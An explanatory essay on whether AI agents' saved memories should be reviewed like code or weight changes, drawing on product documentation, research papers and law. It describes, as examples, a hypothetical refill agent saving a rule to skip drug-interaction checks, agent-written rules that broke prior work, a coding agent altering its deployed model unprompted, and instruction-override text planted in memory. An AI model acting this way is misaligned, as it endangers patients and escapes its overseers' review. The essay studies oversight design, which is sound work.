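# Should an AI agent's learned memory updates be reviewed as self-modification?

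## How an AI agent changes without retraining

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task over many steps. The model reads a request, calls tools such as a database search or an email client, reads the results and picks the next step. Early agents started each task with no memory of previous ones. Many current agents save notes, rules and procedures in files and read them again in later sessions. After months of use, an agent can therefore behave quite differently from the version its developers tested, even though nobody has edited its code or retrained its model.

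Software teams ordinarily review code changes before release, and developers test a new model before switching to it. It is less clear what review a change in an agent's notes should get. Part of the disagreement is over whether such a change counts as self-modification, meaning a lasting change in an agent's behaviour caused by the agent's own activity. Regulators of medical devices met a version of this problem earlier because some of the software they oversee is adaptive (it changes through use) rather than locked (it gives the same result for the same input until its maker updates it).

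*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, explains why agents without lasting memory were easier to reason about. When an agent resets between tasks, a developer can argue for its safety one task at a time: if the current request is harmless and the tool calls are within the agent's permissions, the past is irrelevant. That argument no longer works once a record from March can shape or authorise an action in June.

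### Weights, scaffold and memory

An agent's behaviour can change through its weights, its scaffold or its persistent memory. The weights are the numbers inside the model that determine how it turns input into output, and developers change them by training. The scaffold is the ordinary code around the model that gives it tools, instructions and memory. Persistent memory is stored text or files that the agent can read in later sessions, and a memory update is any addition, edit or deletion there.

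Suppose a company wants its agent to stop sending emails after 8 p.m. It could train the model on examples of evening requests that end without an email, or add a line of code to the scaffold that refuses the email tool after that hour. Someone, possibly the agent itself, could also save the sentence "do not send emails after 8 p.m." in memory. The code blocks the email whatever the model produces, while the saved sentence is only added to the text the model reads, and the model may not follow it. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, has both mechanisms. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes its memory files as "context, not enforced configuration" and points users who need a firm block to a hook, a command that the scaffold runs at a fixed point whatever the model chooses.

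A memory update is easy to read, but its effects are harder to predict. A reader can't tell from the sentence about evening emails whether the agent will also apply it to text messages, or to an urgent email at 8.05.

The categories are also not fully separate. Memory can hold code, such as a script the agent wrote for itself, and the scaffold's code determines which memories the model sees.

### From write to action

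A saved note affects behaviour in four steps: write, consolidate, retrieve, act.

An agent writes to memory by turning an event into a record. Claude Code does this while it works, saving build commands, debugging insights and user preferences that it judges would be useful in a later conversation. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two other methods. In Reflexion, the agent is prompted to explain its error after a failed attempt, and it stores the explanation. In Memory-R1, developers use reinforcement learning (training by reward) to teach specialised sub-agents when to add, update or delete a record. In other systems, a background job writes the records after the conversation ends. OpenAI's *Memories* explains that Codex, the company's programming agent, waits until a thread has been idle for a while so that it doesn't summarise unfinished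 work.

A memory update does not always take effect immediately. According to *Self-improvement*, an unsigned web guide that compares four agents, Hermes loads a copy of its memory when a session starts, so a note saved mid-session reaches the model only in the next session. The delay is meant to reduce computation, but it could also be used to check the note.

An agent's notes pile up, repeat each other and go out of date. Consolidation rewrites many stored notes into fewer, more general ones. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer a background process for this, which they call dreaming. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a job that takes one memory store and the transcripts of up to 100 past sessions and produces a second store. The job merges duplicates, replaces stale entries and adds new insights from the transcripts, so the new store can contain a rule that no single note contained. OpenAI's *Dreaming*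 gives the example of a note that a user is going to Singapore in July. Once July is over, the process rewrites the note to describe a past trip, without the user having to report being back.

Retrieval determines which memories the model reads. At the start of every session, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines, or 25 kilobytes, of an index file, and it opens more detailed files only when it needs them. Other systems search the store for text similar to the request, or rank notes by relevance and age. Lam and colleagues weight each note with a formula from earlier work, w = exp(−(t/η)^κ), where t is the time since the system last retrieved the note, η sets how long notes last, and κ sets whether the decline comes early or late. With η at 30 days and κ at 1, a note keeps about 37% of its weight after 30 days without retrieval and about 5% after 90 days. Their system prunes or archives a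 note whose weight falls below a threshold, so an agent can stop following a rule that nobody decided to remove.

The model then produces its next step from both the retrieved text and the new request. The memory's influence can be hard to notice. Ding and colleagues mention a stored preference that sets the default arguments of a tool call, so the memory never appears as a separate step that someone could question. What happens next may be saved in a new note, and the cycle repeats.

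### Facts, rules, heuristics and scripts

Memories also differ in how an agent uses them. A stored fact, such as a customer's home city, is evidence for the model to weigh. A retrieved rule is a stored instruction that the scaffold adds to the model's context when it seems relevant. Some Claude Code rules, such as one requiring code for a certain interface to check its input, load only when the agent opens matching files. A learned heuristic is a rule of thumb that the agent drew from its past tasks and saved. A saved script is a procedure that the agent can run, and any mistake in it takes effect through the agent's tools as soon as the script runs.

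A retrieved rule differs from a learned heuristic in where it came from. A senior engineer may have written "run the tests before committing" after years of experience, or the agent may have inferred it from three sessions, and it looks the same on disk either way. Ding and colleagues note that a reflection on a single failed run can become a "plausible but unproven durable rule". Scripts can also arise from experience. *Self-improvement* reports that the consolidation job in Codex may create a separate skill file when the same sequence of tool calls recurs in several sessions.

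Few systems record these differences. According to the survey, an advisory note and a procedure with side effects usually pass through the same storage and retrieval machinery, and the agent trusts both equally. Anyone who wants to review scripts but not facts therefore first needs a way to tell them apart.

### What current products store

Anthropic's Managed Agents service lets developers run agents on the company's platform. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, a memory store on the service is a collection of text documents that appears to the agent as a folder, which it edits with its ordinary file tools. The agent can read and write to the store unless the developer makes it read-only, which suits reference material that many agents share. Developers can also edit the documents directly. Every change creates a version that cannot be altered. Anthropic keeps each version for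 30 days, and keeps the recent versions of a document still in use for longer.

ChatGPT draws on a wider and vaguer set of sources. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists saved memories, past chats, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. Users can correct or delete saved memories and enter corrections on a summary page. Parents can manage the controls for a linked teenager's account, and workspace administrators can do so for their members. But OpenAI says the summary leaves things out, and deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it. Selecting "Don't mention this again" can reduce future references to something without removing its source.

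The programming agents Claude Code and Codex keep their memories as files on the user's machine. Anthropic turns Claude Code's notes on by default and invites users to edit or delete them as plain text. OpenAI leaves Codex's memories off by default and advises users not to rely on editing the files by hand as their main control. It recommends keeping any rule that must always apply in documents the team maintains itself.

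### What review can mean

People use "review" for at least three different arrangements. In the first, a person approves an update before the agent can use it. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes this option for dreaming, where developers can let the process update memory automatically or look at the changes before they take effect. Dreaming writes to a new store and never alters the original, so a developer who dislikes the result can delete it. By default, the agent's ordinary writes go without approval into a read-write store, where other sessions that share the store can read them.

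Approving a memory is different from approving an action. OpenAI lets teams decide when a shared workplace agent needs approval, and gives editing a spreadsheet as an example of a sensitive step. The person who approves that edit may not see the note in the agent's memory that led to it.

In the second arrangement, the update has to pass a test. A developer could run the agent on the same set of cases with and without the new memory and compare the results with those of the baseline, the version that someone last reviewed and authorised. An automatic screen takes less effort. According to *Self-improvement*, Hermes compares every write with eleven text patterns typical of attacks, such as an order to ignore previous instructions, and rejects any that match. This kind of screen can stop hostile wording, but it misses a foolish rule that is politely worded. Approval and testing are both gates,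 meaning checks that a change must pass before it takes effect.

The third arrangement has no gate, so updates take effect immediately and someone inspects a log later. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log that shows which agent and session a memory came from, and an option to restore an earlier state. This arrangement takes the least effort and leaves the agent free to learn as it works. Whether it counts as review depends on whether anyone reads the log, and how soon.

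Research has focused mostly on writing and retrieving memories. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded, 269 deal with retrieval and 200 with writing. Only 87 address checking a record before use, most of them indirectly, and 27 offer any form of rollback. These publication counts are weak evidence of how companies run their agents, but they suggest that a clinic or bank that wanted to check records before use would find fewer designs to copy than it would for writing or retrieval.

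### A clinic agent and six updates

A hypothetical clinic uses an agent to handle prescription refills. For each request, the agent reads the patient's record, confirms that the clinic stocks the drug, and checks for dangerous interactions with the patient's other medicines. It then either issues the renewal or passes the request to a clinician, and keeps a note on the request. The clinic would need its own memory system for these notes. Anthropic lists Managed Agents as not eligible under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. OpenAI disables ChatGPT's newer memory feature by default in healthcare customers' workspaces and tells those customers not to enter patients' health information when they use it.

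Over a few weeks, six things change:

1. A patient prefers morning calls. The patient mentions this on the phone and the agent saves it.
2. Staff replace the list of stocked drugs. The agent consults the new list from the next request onward.
3. The agent saves the heuristic "repeat requests get approved, so skip the interaction check". It has watched clinicians approve nearly every repeat request that it passed to them, though all of those requests had been through the check.
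4. The agent saves a script that renews prescriptions in batches. Until then it had worked through requests one at a time.
5. A nightly job turns 400 notes into 12 rules. In the morning the agent reads the rules instead of the notes.
6. Overnight training on the same 400 notes adjusts a small set of weights. In the morning the agent has no new text to read.

Update 6 is included for comparison and is not a memory update. Developers can do this kind of training with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the original weights and leaves those weights unchanged. Ding and colleagues describe research systems that already use LoRA as a form of memory. PEAM turns retrieved memories into skills, with a separate add-on for each category. TMEM trains its add-on while the agent is still working on the task.

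Updates 5 and 6 start from the same notes and could leave the agent with much the same habits. The clinic can read the 12 rules but not the add-on. If the agent handles Monday's requests identically after either update, anyone who would review update 6 but not update 5 needs a reason other than how the agent behaves on Monday.

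## The case for reviewing memory updates like code and weight changes

When a clinic approves a refill agent, it approves how the agent behaves, which depends on the agent's model, code and memory together. Whoever signed off presumably watched tests of one particular combination of the three, most likely with an empty memory. If a new note changes how the agent handles requests, the old test results describe an agent the clinic no longer runs, just as they would if someone had swapped the model.

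People who hold this view conclude that a memory update should have to pass review before it takes effect, as a code or weight change would. The effort can vary with the change. A software team may spend a minute reviewing a corrected typo and a week reviewing a change to its payment code, but both go through the same process. Proponents object to exempting all memory updates from that process because they are text.

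Few would deny that an agent's behaviour depends partly on its memory, but whether the original approval covered its current memories is easier to dispute. Developers test a model on thousands of different inputs so that nobody has to approve each new one. Stored notes could count as more inputs of the same kind, but only if the tests included memories like those the agent now has. Tests with an empty memory store would not have included the refill agent's heuristic about skipping the interaction check.

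### Five layers that can change

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, develops the argument in detail. The starting point was a live agent called Aineko, which edits its own character files, keeps several kinds of memory, runs continuously and acts on the internet. Tallam divides such an agent into five layers:

1. Pretraining, the long first stage of training, gives the model its general abilities.
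2. Post-training alignment sets its default behaviour and what it refuses to do.
3. Self-narrative consists of files that describe the agent's character and role.
4. Memory holds what the agent has stored, along with the mechanisms that decide what is worth storing.
5. Weight-level adaptation covers any training that happens after release and draws on the agent's own behaviour.

An agent's self-description is stored text, like its memory. The model reads it in every session, unlike other notes, and a person can easily compare, approve or restore versions of it.

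Tallam then describes how the agent changes from one moment to the next:

x_{t+1} = M(x_t, u_t, e_t, a_t)

Here x_t is the agent's whole state at time t, including all five layers. The task it receives is u_t, the feedback from its surroundings is e_t, and the action it takes is a_t. M stands for everything that can rewrite the state, including the scaffold, the memory system and any training under way. The action depends on the state and the task, and it helps determine the next state. In the clinic, the agent passes a repeat request to a clinician (a_t), the clinician approves it (e_t), and after enough of these the agent saves its heuristic about skipping the check. Its state has then changed by the time it handles the next refill, although the model and code are the same.

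Overseers see only part of x_t. Drift is the gap that builds up between an agent and its baseline over many small changes. Tallam measures it by adding up how far each layer has moved, weighted by the layer's importance for safety. This total may grow much faster than the part an overseer can observe.

The layers also affect one another, so reviewing only one of them is risky. A changed self-description affects what the agent notices, then what it stores, and eventually what text is available for training. The clinic's update 6 trains on the same 400 notes as update 5. If those notes include the heuristic about skipping checks and nobody reviewed it as text, training can carry it into the weights, where nobody can read it.

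Tallam also expects uneven review to push changes into the layers that are watched less. This can happen even if the agent isn't scheming. Suppose the clinic rewards quick turnaround and tests every weight change but ignores the notes. Shortcuts that would fail the test can still build up in memory, because that is the easier route to the same result. This is plausible, but Tallam offers no experiment on it. The paper's experiments test whether restoring an old self-description also restores the old behaviour.

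The layers are still not equal. Tallam describes editing the self-description as changing the instruction, and editing the weights as changing whatever interprets it.

### The governance-load score

To compare the layers, Tallam gives each a "governance load", a rough measure of how hard it is to oversee:

g = μc(1 − r) / (o + ε)

The change rate μ is how often the layer changes, and the coupling c is how strongly it affects later behaviour. Reversibility r is how fully someone can undo a change, and observability o is how easily someone can see it. All four range from 0 to 1. The small constant ε, set at 0.05, keeps the score from becoming very large when o is close to zero. A layer therefore scores high if its changes are frequent, strongly affect later behaviour, and are hard to undo and hard to see.

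| Layer | μ | c | r | o | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Post-training alignment | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Self-narrative | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Memory | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Weight-level adaptation | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

Memory scores 0.61, which is 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.65 = 0.364 divided by 0.60. Weights have a smaller numerator, 0.18, but their denominator is also smaller, at 0.20, so they score 0.90. The self-description scores only 0.02, even though it changes more often than anything else, because people can read it and restore it.

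These inputs are Tallam's illustrations, not measurements. If the change rate for weights is 0.10 instead of 0.20, their score falls to 0.45 and memory ranks highest. The two layers score the same when that rate is about 0.135. Memory's score is just as sensitive. If a store keeps every earlier version, and restoring one undoes a change as fully as it does for a self-description (r = 0.95), memory scores 0.05. But r is an input, so the formula can't show whether restoring the text really undoes its effects. Tallam calls the formula a conceptual instrument and not a calibrated benchmark, which seems right. It is a useful list of things to ask about a layer, but the ranking can't justify a policy.

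The right change rate for weights also depends on the agent. A clinic that rents access to a closed model can't retrain it, so weight-level adaptation doesn't apply and memory has by far the highest score. For agents whose weights can be changed, the rate may soon rise. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave an open model with 27 billion parameters access to its own weights and let it run itself on practice problems. They blocked ordinary training, so the model had to choose every new value by reasoning. Its best edit made it 6.6 percentage points more accurate on 490 mathematics problems it had not seen, and the sessions that produced the largest gains each took a few hours on one graphics processor. Smaller models in the same family either made no edit or made edits that broke them. If agents came to edit their weights as often as their notes,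 with μ at 0.70 for both, the score for weights would be 3.15, about five times that of memory.

### Context as an implicit weight change

Recent theory weakens the distinction behind an obvious objection to the whole-state argument, which is that the weights are the model, while memory is only something the model reads.

Most current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer adds information from the earlier text to each token (a word or piece of a word), and a component called the MLP then multiplies the result by a matrix of weights. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves that a block can produce the same output for a token without some of the earlier text if its MLP weights are changed slightly to compensate.

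Call the attention layer's output a without the context and a + δ with it, and call the MLP's first weight matrix W. With the context, the matrix produces W(a + δ). The same result comes from a alone if the matrix changes by

ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

because multiplying ΔW by a gives exactly Wδ. Ordinary numbers show the idea. Let W be 5, and let the attention output be 2 without the context and 3 with it. The block computes 5 × 3 = 15. A weight of 7.5 would give the same 15 from the original 2.

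The model reads the context with its ordinary weights unchanged, and the altered matrix is another way to describe the result. The proof requires little more than that a is not zero. It holds for any context and any weights, even the random ones a model has before training, so on its own it is not evidence of learning. Dherin and colleagues looked for a closer link to learning in small transformers trained on linear regression, the task of fitting a straight-line rule to examples. They compared the implicit updates with ordinary training on the same examples. Both reduced the error in similar ways, and the updates pointed in similar directions.

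Fitting lines is very different from reading clinic notes. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the theory to blocks deeper in the stack, but it also tests the theory on linear regression and leaves models trained on language for later work. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) closes much of this gap. Its proof covers the designs of several families of language models, including Gemma, Llama and Falcon, and its tests use models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

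In one test, the prompt asked for a weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. The researchers removed the prompt and recalculated the model's weights before each new token. At full numerical precision, the altered model picked the same tokens as the original model with the prompt. At a lower precision, it matched 87.5% of them, and a more stable calculation raised that to 100%.

The proof depends on a model's design, not its size, so it should apply to much larger models built the same way. But the experiments only cover models of up to 7 billion parameters, and outsiders know too little about the designs of the leading closed models to check whether the proof applies to them. Goldwaser and colleagues add that being able to rewrite a context as a weight change doesn't show that the model learns that way.

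The equivalent weight also has to be recalculated for each token. If the attention output for another token is 4 without the context and 5 with it, the matching weight is 6.25, and no single value works for both tokens. A saved note is therefore not exactly equivalent to one lasting weight change.

In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) tested how closely a single fixed change to a model's weights could reproduce the effect of a prompt. They ran Gemma 3 1B with and without an instruction on a set of examples, computed the one patch to the weights that best reproduced the difference, and then removed the instruction. The patched model added and multiplied perfectly, as the original did with its prompt. It scored 92.7% on French-to-English translation, against 97.4% for the prompted original, and 47.6% against 79% on naming the capitals of countries. The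 patch could also encode 32 invented facts with 91% accuracy, but performance fell sharply when the questions were reworded.

The theory shows that unchanged weights don't guarantee an agent will behave as it did in testing. It doesn't measure how much a particular note matters. The patient's preference for morning calls and the heuristic about skipping checks each have an equivalent weight change, but only the heuristic endangers anyone.

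### Models that update their weights while reading

Some designs change weights during use, a technique called test-time training. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) built a model that keeps training on the text it reads. It predicts each next token, measures its errors and adjusts some of its weights after about every 1,000 tokens. Its attention layers cover only the last 8,000 tokens, so it must store most of what it retains from earlier text in the changed weights. Only the MLPs in the last quarter of the blocks change, and each of those blocks has a second, frozen MLP to protect what the model had already learned. On a 128,000-token text, the 3-billion-parameter version ran 2.7 times as fast as a model whose attention covers the whole text.

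*In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) added this ability to an existing model, Qwen3-4B, by letting the last matrix in its MLPs change as the model reads. This took some further training but no new architecture.

Requiring review of every weight change would make little sense for a model like Tandon's, which updates itself about 128 times while reading a single text of 128,000 tokens. Such updates need not outlast the text. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) describes these "fast weights" as memory for one sequence, while the ordinary trained weights stay fixed. Some of the designs may not even involve learning in a meaningful sense. *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (Liu, Elflein and colleagues, 2026) showed that a broad class of them does the same computation as a form of attention, the standard way of handling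 context. That result concerns designs that learn to match stored keys with values, whereas Tandon's model trains on predicting the next token.

Instructions written as text can also be moved into a model's weights. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) describes context distillation, which trains a model to answer without a prompt as it would have answered with it. A LoRA add-on can hold the result. The same instruction could therefore stay in a text file for years, in the weights for a few seconds, or in an add-on until someone deletes it, so a reviewer can't tell how long a change will last from where the agent stores it. This supports the case against exempting memory from review just because it is text, but it also shows that "review it like a weight change" is less definite than it sounds.

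### Is every prompt a modification?

If context acts like a weight change, then every request modifies the agent, even a greeting. A critic could fairly object that this argument is too broad, because it would require reviewing messages that clearly don't need it.

The implicit-weight theory cannot distinguish saved notes from new requests, because both reach the model as context. Tallam's equation can, because a request enters as u_t, outside the state, and becomes part of the agent only if M writes some of it into x_{t+1}. On this view, the changes that matter are those that persist into later sessions. This excludes greetings and fast weights that vanish with the text, but includes saved notes, LoRA add-ons and the edits that Fan and colleagues studied.

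Persistence comes in degrees, though. A session can run for days, and an instruction from its first minute may govern everything the agent does until the session ends. A note in a permanent store may have no effect because the agent never retrieves it.

A change can also do harm before it becomes permanent. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the agent responds to a failure by writing a rule meant to prevent the next one, and an external program decides whether to keep it. The program replays up to three failed cases and two that had gone well. It keeps the rule only if a failed case improves by at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 and no score in any case drops by that much. When no suitable past case exists, the agent tries the rule in its next three sessions. At the clinic, an agent trying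 a new rule could skip interaction checks for real patients in all three.

The results still support having a gate. The program rejected 383 rules after replaying old cases. Of these, 211 had fixed the failure that prompted them but made something else worse. A reviewer who asked only whether each rule solved its problem would have accepted all 211. The scores measure how reliably the agent completed tasks, so they are weak evidence about safety, and the gate is designed for an agent that isn't trying to get around it. But even though the agents' weights never changed, their own rules often broke things that had worked.

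If persistence were the only test for self-modification, the clinic's new list of stocked drugs would also count, even though staff added it. Requiring that the agent also wrote the change excludes the list and fits the ordinary meaning of the term. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, for an agent that changes the deployed model without being instructed to, as a coding agent did in the company's tests.

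The whole-state argument makes it harder to justify treating memory updates differently according to who wrote them. If a manager types "skip the interaction check" into the agent's memory, patients face the same risk as if the agent had written it. But the manager chose those words and can answer for them. That accountability may be a good reason to send the two changes through different reviews, even though they affect the agent's behaviour in the same way.

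It can also be unclear in practice who authored an update. The agent may write down a preference that a patient stated, or save an instruction that an outsider hid in a message. A more workable test is who decided to store the change, regardless of who supplied the words. By that test, the agent is the author of the phone preference, the hidden instruction, the heuristic and the batch script. The nightly jobs in updates 5 and 6 are less clear, because the clinic scheduled both but no person chose the 12 rules or the new weights. The answer must be the same for both jobs, since they differ only in where the result is stored.

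Persistence and authorship together deal with the objection about greetings. They also put the preference for morning calls in the same class as the heuristic about skipping checks, because the agent chose to save both and both will still be there next month. A clinic that wants to approve the first and reject the second needs to ask what each will lead the agent to do.

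## The case for treating memory as data

Ordinary software also behaves differently when its data changes. If a nurse enters a penicillin allergy in a patient's record, the hospital's prescribing system may block an order the next morning, but nobody reviews the entry as a new release of the software. The hospital has tested the program that reads allergies, and it trusts its staff to enter them correctly and fix mistakes. People who see an agent's memory as data would handle it the same way. The developer would test the model and the scaffold, and the agent's users would maintain its notes.

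This answers part of the whole-state argument. An agent's behaviour depends on its memory, but a prescribing system's behaviour also depends on its records, so a change in behaviour doesn't by itself make an update a software change.

Few people explicitly argue that an agent's memory should be treated as data. The position is mostly implicit in laws and company policies that require a new assessment when someone trains a model or releases a new one, but not when an agent saves notes. The people who wrote those rules didn't argue that memory is harmless, and some may not have considered it. The better arguments are based on how memory works and whom it concerns.

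### What a saved note leaves alone

Someone at the clinic can find the heuristic about skipping checks in the agent's memory and delete it, but nobody can pick it out of the add-on from update 6. When the clinic deletes it from memory, it knows what it is deleting, though this may not remove everything that followed from the heuristic.

Designers of agents often treat memory as the lightest kind of change. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) ranks three levels of agent evolution by how permanent they are and how much computation they take, and puts stored lessons at the bottom. A second agent writes these lessons, which otherwise resemble the explanations that Reflexion stores after a failed attempt. But the framework counts saving a lesson as a change to the agent's behaviour. Lessons rank low because they take little computation and are easy to remove, so the ranking doesn't show that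 their effects are small.

A stronger argument is that notes leave the model's underlying abilities unchanged. *Agent Self-Improvement with Frozen Weights* (2026) offers some support. A teacher model wrote notes for an agent built on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, while the agent's weights stayed fixed. The teacher could raise the agent's scores by trying many notes and keeping the best, without learning anything from the agent's failures. The researchers therefore also ran the teacher through the same selection process without showing it the agent's sessions, but this control only partly separated the two sources of improvement. The lessons brought no demonstrated gain in the retail conversations of τ², a test for customer-service agents. The study also cites earlier work in which lessons from failures fixed the original tasks but rarely helped with new ones. On the SkillsBench benchmark,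 agents scored 42.9% with skills they had written themselves and 45.5% with none.

Larger models may write better notes, so these results could soon be out of date. A bigger problem is that the argument covers only dangers that depend on new abilities. It is a fairly good reason not to retest whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon each time an agent learns a customer's address. It offers little reassurance about the clinic, because skipping an interaction check requires no new ability.

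Formal review is also slow compared with the rate at which agents save memories. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, records that in October 2024 it changed when a model needs a comprehensive assessment, from after three months' worth of post-training improvements to after six. The shorter interval had pushed its teams to test frequently rather than thoroughly. An agent that saves 20 notes each working day would write about 1,300 in three months. At that rate, "review it as we would review a new model" can't be meant literally. Nobody proposes a full assessment of each note, and a clinic could read a single sentence in a few seconds.

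### Notes that nobody else should read

An AI assistant with access to a woman's email may save that she is pregnant or looking for another job. If a reviewer at the vendor had to approve each memory before the assistant could use it, a rule meant to protect her would expose these secrets to a stranger who otherwise had no reason to see them. She would also lose some control, since the vendor could reject a preference she had chosen that affects nobody else.

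OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with California and EU law on advanced models, lists model weights, training data and customer data as separate assets to protect from unauthorised access. Users' memories seem to belong with customer data, although OpenAI doesn't say so. Because the list concerns security, it doesn't rule out review by someone with permission to read the memories.

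Privacy is a good reason to be careful about who reviews a memory and how, but a weaker reason to have no review. The user can approve her own memories, and a program can compare the agent's behaviour with and without a note, so that no person has to read it. At the clinic, staff who already have access to a patient's record could read the agent's notes about that patient. The heuristic about skipping checks contains nothing personal, so reviewing it raises no privacy concern.

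Some notes are harder to classify. Suppose the agent saves "this patient exaggerates her pain, so her refills can wait". The note is private, but it is also a rule that could hurt her, and she would probably want somebody to catch it.

The argument from ownership has a similar limit. The user of a personal assistant mostly bears the consequences of her notes, but an agent that serves a clinic can save a note about a shortcut it learned from one patient's requests and apply it to the next patient, who neither owns the note nor knows about it.

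### Laws that start from training

The EU's AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. In July 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines on when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the modification must lead to a "significant change" in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is more categorical. It says a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only in "exceptional circumstances", which it equates with meeting the one-third test, and that most fine-tuning falls below this threshold.

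Writing a note involves no training, so a memory update scores zero on this test however much it changes the agent. But the clinic's overnight training in update 6 would also pass unnoticed. Another law firm, Freshfields, explains that a modifier who can't estimate the original model's compute uses fixed figures instead: a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for others. Suppose the 400 notes average 200 tokens each and the clinic's model has 8 billion parameters. A common estimate for training is six operations per parameter per token, which gives

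6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 80,000 ≈ 3.8 × 10¹⁵ operations

for one pass through the notes. Even the lower threshold is about 3.3 × 10²², so the clinic could train on its notes almost nine million times before reaching it. The EU test therefore doesn't separate memory from weights in any way that would matter to the clinic. It separates very large training runs from everything else.

The test also doesn't apply to the original developer. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), any later development by the original provider, including fine-tuning, is part of the same model's life cycle and never creates a new model. Developers of the most powerful models can still face a new risk assessment under the EU's code of practice. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes an assessment before each major deployment decision, such as releasing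 a new model or making "a significant update of an existing one". A developer that gave all its users' agents a new memory system might have to treat that as a significant update, but one agent's note seems very unlikely to qualify.

*California SB 53* (2025), archived in AGORA's collection of AI laws, has been in force since January 2026 and uses a similar trigger. It applies to frontier models, which are trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning and other material modifications. Developers must publish a transparency report before deploying a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law does not define "substantially modified" and leaves each developer with annual revenue above $500 million to explain in its own framework how it decides. Anthropic used nearly the same words in its proposals for transparency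 rules, which asked developers to update their documentation "if models are substantially modified".

The law's definitions and reporting duties mention weights but not memory. A developer must report unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights if it results in death or injury, but has no matching duty to report tampering with an agent's memory. The tampering would be reportable if it led to another kind of critical incident, such as a fatal loss of control over the model.

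None of this amounts to a considered judgement that memory is only data. SB 53 addresses catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A refill agent that skips interaction checks could kill a patient and still fall far short of that definition. The law's definition of a frontier model may also change, because California's Department of Technology must recommend, by January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update it.

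### When AI companies test again

The companies' policies also treat the model as the unit of review. Under the policy that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months on the risks of its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. If it finds that a model used only inside the company poses risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those already covered, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The 2024 version had a six-month trigger and also required an assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute. The current policy doesn't mention memory.

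Regular testing could still catch some effects of memory. An agent that had drifted since January might behave oddly in a June test, but only if the testers ran it with the notes it had saved by then, which Anthropic's policy does not require.

OpenAI's approach fits less well with the claim that notes don't change a model's abilities. The company tests models before deployment but treats the results as a lower bound on what a model can do because, it says, better scaffolds and elicitation methods may later reveal more. Saved scripts and heuristics could plausibly do the same. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, a news summary, reports that OpenAI considers at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It must revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities or if new integrations increase the risk.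 Connecting an agent to a memory store might count as an integration, but adding a note to the store probably wouldn't.

OpenAI also goes beyond its legal duties with its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which tracks capabilities that could cause severe harm. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company requires safeguards before it deploys any covered "system" that could amplify existing routes to such harm. A system can include more than a model, so this wording could cover memory, but only if the danger were severe.

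One of Anthropic's thresholds applies regardless of where an agent stores what it learns. It concerns AI that automates AI research, and Anthropic says it is meant to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement". The company would consider it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It would also consider it crossed if AI progress doubled in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation, and seemed likely to keep accelerating. An agent that became a much better researcher by keeping notes would count in the same way as one that improved through new weights.

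### Is a system with fixed weights improving itself?

*AQuA* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents two such research systems for financial trading. One looks for signals that predict prices, and the other designs forecasting models. In each round, a system proposes a hypothesis, implements it, tests it on market data and records the result. It reads that record before proposing the next one. The forecasting system reached an information coefficient (roughly, the correlation between predicted and actual returns) of 0.0843 on US shares, against 0.0613 for the strongest conventional model under the same test.

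Neither system changes its language model or the program that scores its work. Guo and colleagues nevertheless call the process recursive self-improvement, in a "bounded, research-process-level sense". *Does Persistent Memory Without Weight Updates Count as Recursive Self-Improvement?*, a short unsigned digest from Daily News, reports that critics would call it "memory-augmented research automation" and think it falls short of a system rewriting its own code or architecture. The digest names none of these critics, so it is poor evidence of how many people hold the view. Their worry is still reasonable, because some people expect recursive self-improvement to lead to superintelligence, and using the term for a research log could mislead people about how close that is.

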